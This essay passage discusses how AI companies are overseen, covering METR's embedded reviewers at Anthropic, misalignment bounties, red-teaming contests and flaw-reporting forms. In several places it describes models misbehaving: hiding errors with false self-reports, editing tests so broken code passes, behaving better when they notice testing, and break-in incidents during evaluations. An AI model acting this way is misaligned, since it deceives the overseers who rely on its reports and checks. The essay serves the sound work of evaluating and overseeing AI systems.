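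In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. They have company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still make them remove some sensitive information.

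In exchange for access, METR accepts limits on what it may publish. The older terms that covered its October review of misalignment let Anthropic block publication or cut any part of the text. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed only some wording and improved some of its methodology in response to the company's comments. Under the November terms, Anthropic could remove only non-public information, and METR could tell readers when it had. But this time Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers move faster.

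The two reviews differ because METR saw much more in November. A reviewer who has seen how a company does its research can hardly explain a conclusion without revealing some of the company's secrets, which is a much smaller problem for a reviewer who has read only one report. METR could state its conclusions freely, including in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. That is a lot to ask of readers, because METR also said that much of the hidden evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

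In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), published in September, Ajeya Cotra of METR had argued that outside scientists should have to trust only that evaluators aren't lying, not that they have judged hard scientific questions correctly. She added that publishing the evidence also lets scientists tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, though she accepted that companies would insist on some cuts. The November assessment fell well short of this ideal, but METR did list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss.

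*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people. Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

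METR's record answers some of this. In May, METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had failed to support its conclusion. An evaluator that wanted only to please the company would not have written that, and METR's reviews since Gyges wrote have been just as blunt. But METR has never had to say that a catastrophic risk was high, which is when a company under commercial pressure would be most tempted to end the arrangement. METR can also only publish its criticism, and can't make Anthropic fix anything.

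Bounty hunters are independent in a different way. The company sets the rules and judges their reports, but it doesn't choose who takes part, and they don't depend on its goodwill to keep working with it. However, they can examine only the products it sells.

### Why payment per flaw suits OLMo better

A program that pays per flaw needs a rule for when to pay. The OLMo panel had to improvise one, but it could apply the rule by comparing the intended behavior described in the card with the actual behavior shown by the software. No comparable rule exists for misalignment. Cotra says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish test results, but training may have just taught the models to do well on those tests. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well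 as access, according to EconoTimes.

When a bounty hunter sets up a scenario in which a model lies, the lie is also weaker evidence than it seems. The model may have treated the scenario as fiction or guessed what the hunter wanted to see. Or it may have noticed that it was being tested and behaved better than usual. Staff can't find out which of these happened by rerunning the scenario.

The break-ins of 2026 show why access matters. They happened in evaluations that Anthropic ran with a partner, on models without the cyber safeguards that the public versions have, so no outside bounty hunter could have come across them. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. Four incidents in 9.2 million transcripts is about one in 2.3 million, so even an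 outsider who could have run the same tests 10,000 times would have had less than a 1 percent chance of seeing one.

Flaws this rare would also fail a reproducibility rule like OpenAI's, which requires a hijack to work at least half the time. A severe misalignment flaw might appear only once, in circumstances that staff can't recreate.

Reviewers avoid these problems if they are free to pursue whatever questions a company's argument raises and don't earn more for finding something. They can say that a company's claim lacks support, as METR did in May, without producing a flaw. A bounty hunter could not have submitted that finding to any bounty program. Bounties also don't pay for the weeks someone spends showing that a worrying transcript has an innocent explanation.

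### What a misalignment bounty could pay for

Even so, bounties might help with the part of Anthropic's argument that looks hardest to defend. The company's August report lists as a limitation that misalignment appearing only in particular situations may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. Thousands of outsiders will think of more odd situations than six people inside a company. Evidence from HackerOne also suggests that a new hunter usually adds more than extra hours from an existing one.

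The program would have to avoid paying for single transcripts, or it would get the flood of $50 jailbreaks again. It could ask each hunter for a repeatable situation and a control that differs only in the model's reason to misbehave. For example, a model has to report on its own work after making an error, and in the control it made no error. If it gives a false account in 30 of 100 runs but only 2 of 100 control runs, it is probably hiding the error and not just writing inaccurate reports. Staff could check this in an afternoon. They could then search their own logs for similar cases to see whether the behaviour happens outside the hunter's test.

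Bounties for reward gaming should be easier to price than bounties for deception. Reward gaming means getting a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure, such as when a model edits a program's tests so that the broken program passes. The edited tests are visible, so nobody has to guess at the model's motives.

In August 2025 OpenAI tried something close to this. It offered $500,000 in prizes, through a contest on the data science site Kaggle, for new flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model anyone could download. Its suggested topics included deception and reward gaming. Entrants could run the model on their own computers as often as they liked, which avoided some of the problems with access and repeat runs. But the contest lasted only weeks, and a small public model may behave differently from the much stronger ones a company uses for its own research.

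Companies could extend the idea to their strongest models by giving vetted hunters access under confidentiality, as they do for biology jailbreaks. Hunters would still not see training or internal use, so the bounty would supplement reviewers like METR's, who could check there for the behaviour described in the best reports.

### Protection for people who test models

Testing a model for bad behaviour often means asking it for things that the company's rules forbid. Even a researcher who faces no risk of a lawsuit can lose their account, which ends the research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), whose lead author was Shayne Longpre, therefore proposed that companies make two voluntary promises. The first was the familiar legal safe harbor for people who follow established practices for disclosing flaws. The second, a technical safe harbor, would protect these researchers'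 accounts from suspension.

The proposal's most important condition was that companies should not be the only judges of who was acting in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic had both reserved that decision to their "sole discretion". Such a promise gives researchers little security, because the company can withdraw it from anyone whose findings embarrass it. But letting someone else decide creates a risk for the company, because people who misuse a model may claim afterwards that they were testing it.

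Researchers also have trouble working out where to report the flaws they find. *FLARE-AI* compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, from developers, security agencies and public databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and Anthropic's was the only one of those run by an AI developer. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and some posted jailbreaks on social media instead.

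A flaw in one model often exists in others, because developers train their models in similar ways. Yet there is little evidence that AI companies pass reports on to competitors, so a researcher who wants to alert every affected company has to fill in each one's form.

*FLARE-AI* offers a single form to replace them. The first questions are whether the flaw has already harmed anyone, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. Holding such images can be a crime even as evidence, so the form directs people with those reports to the proper authorities. Everyone else answers as few as six required questions, and the site can forward the report to dozens of developers, agencies and databases in a format their software can read, without keeping a copy. The form accepts any kind of flaw, including ones no attacker could use, an approach that draws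 on a 2025 paper by Longpre and colleagues.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the form's design. Several of the organisations consulted have agreed to receive its reports, including Hugging Face and CERT, a coordination centre that has long handled software vulnerabilities. Nobody has yet measured whether the form brings in more reports or gets flaws fixed faster. By making reports easier to send, it could also overload companies, as happened to curl, particularly since it covers so many kinds of flaw. The form offers researchers no legal protection. Two years after the proposal that companies promise safe harbors to good-faith researchers, the 2026 paper still describes them as essential and leaves the researchers' liability unresolved.
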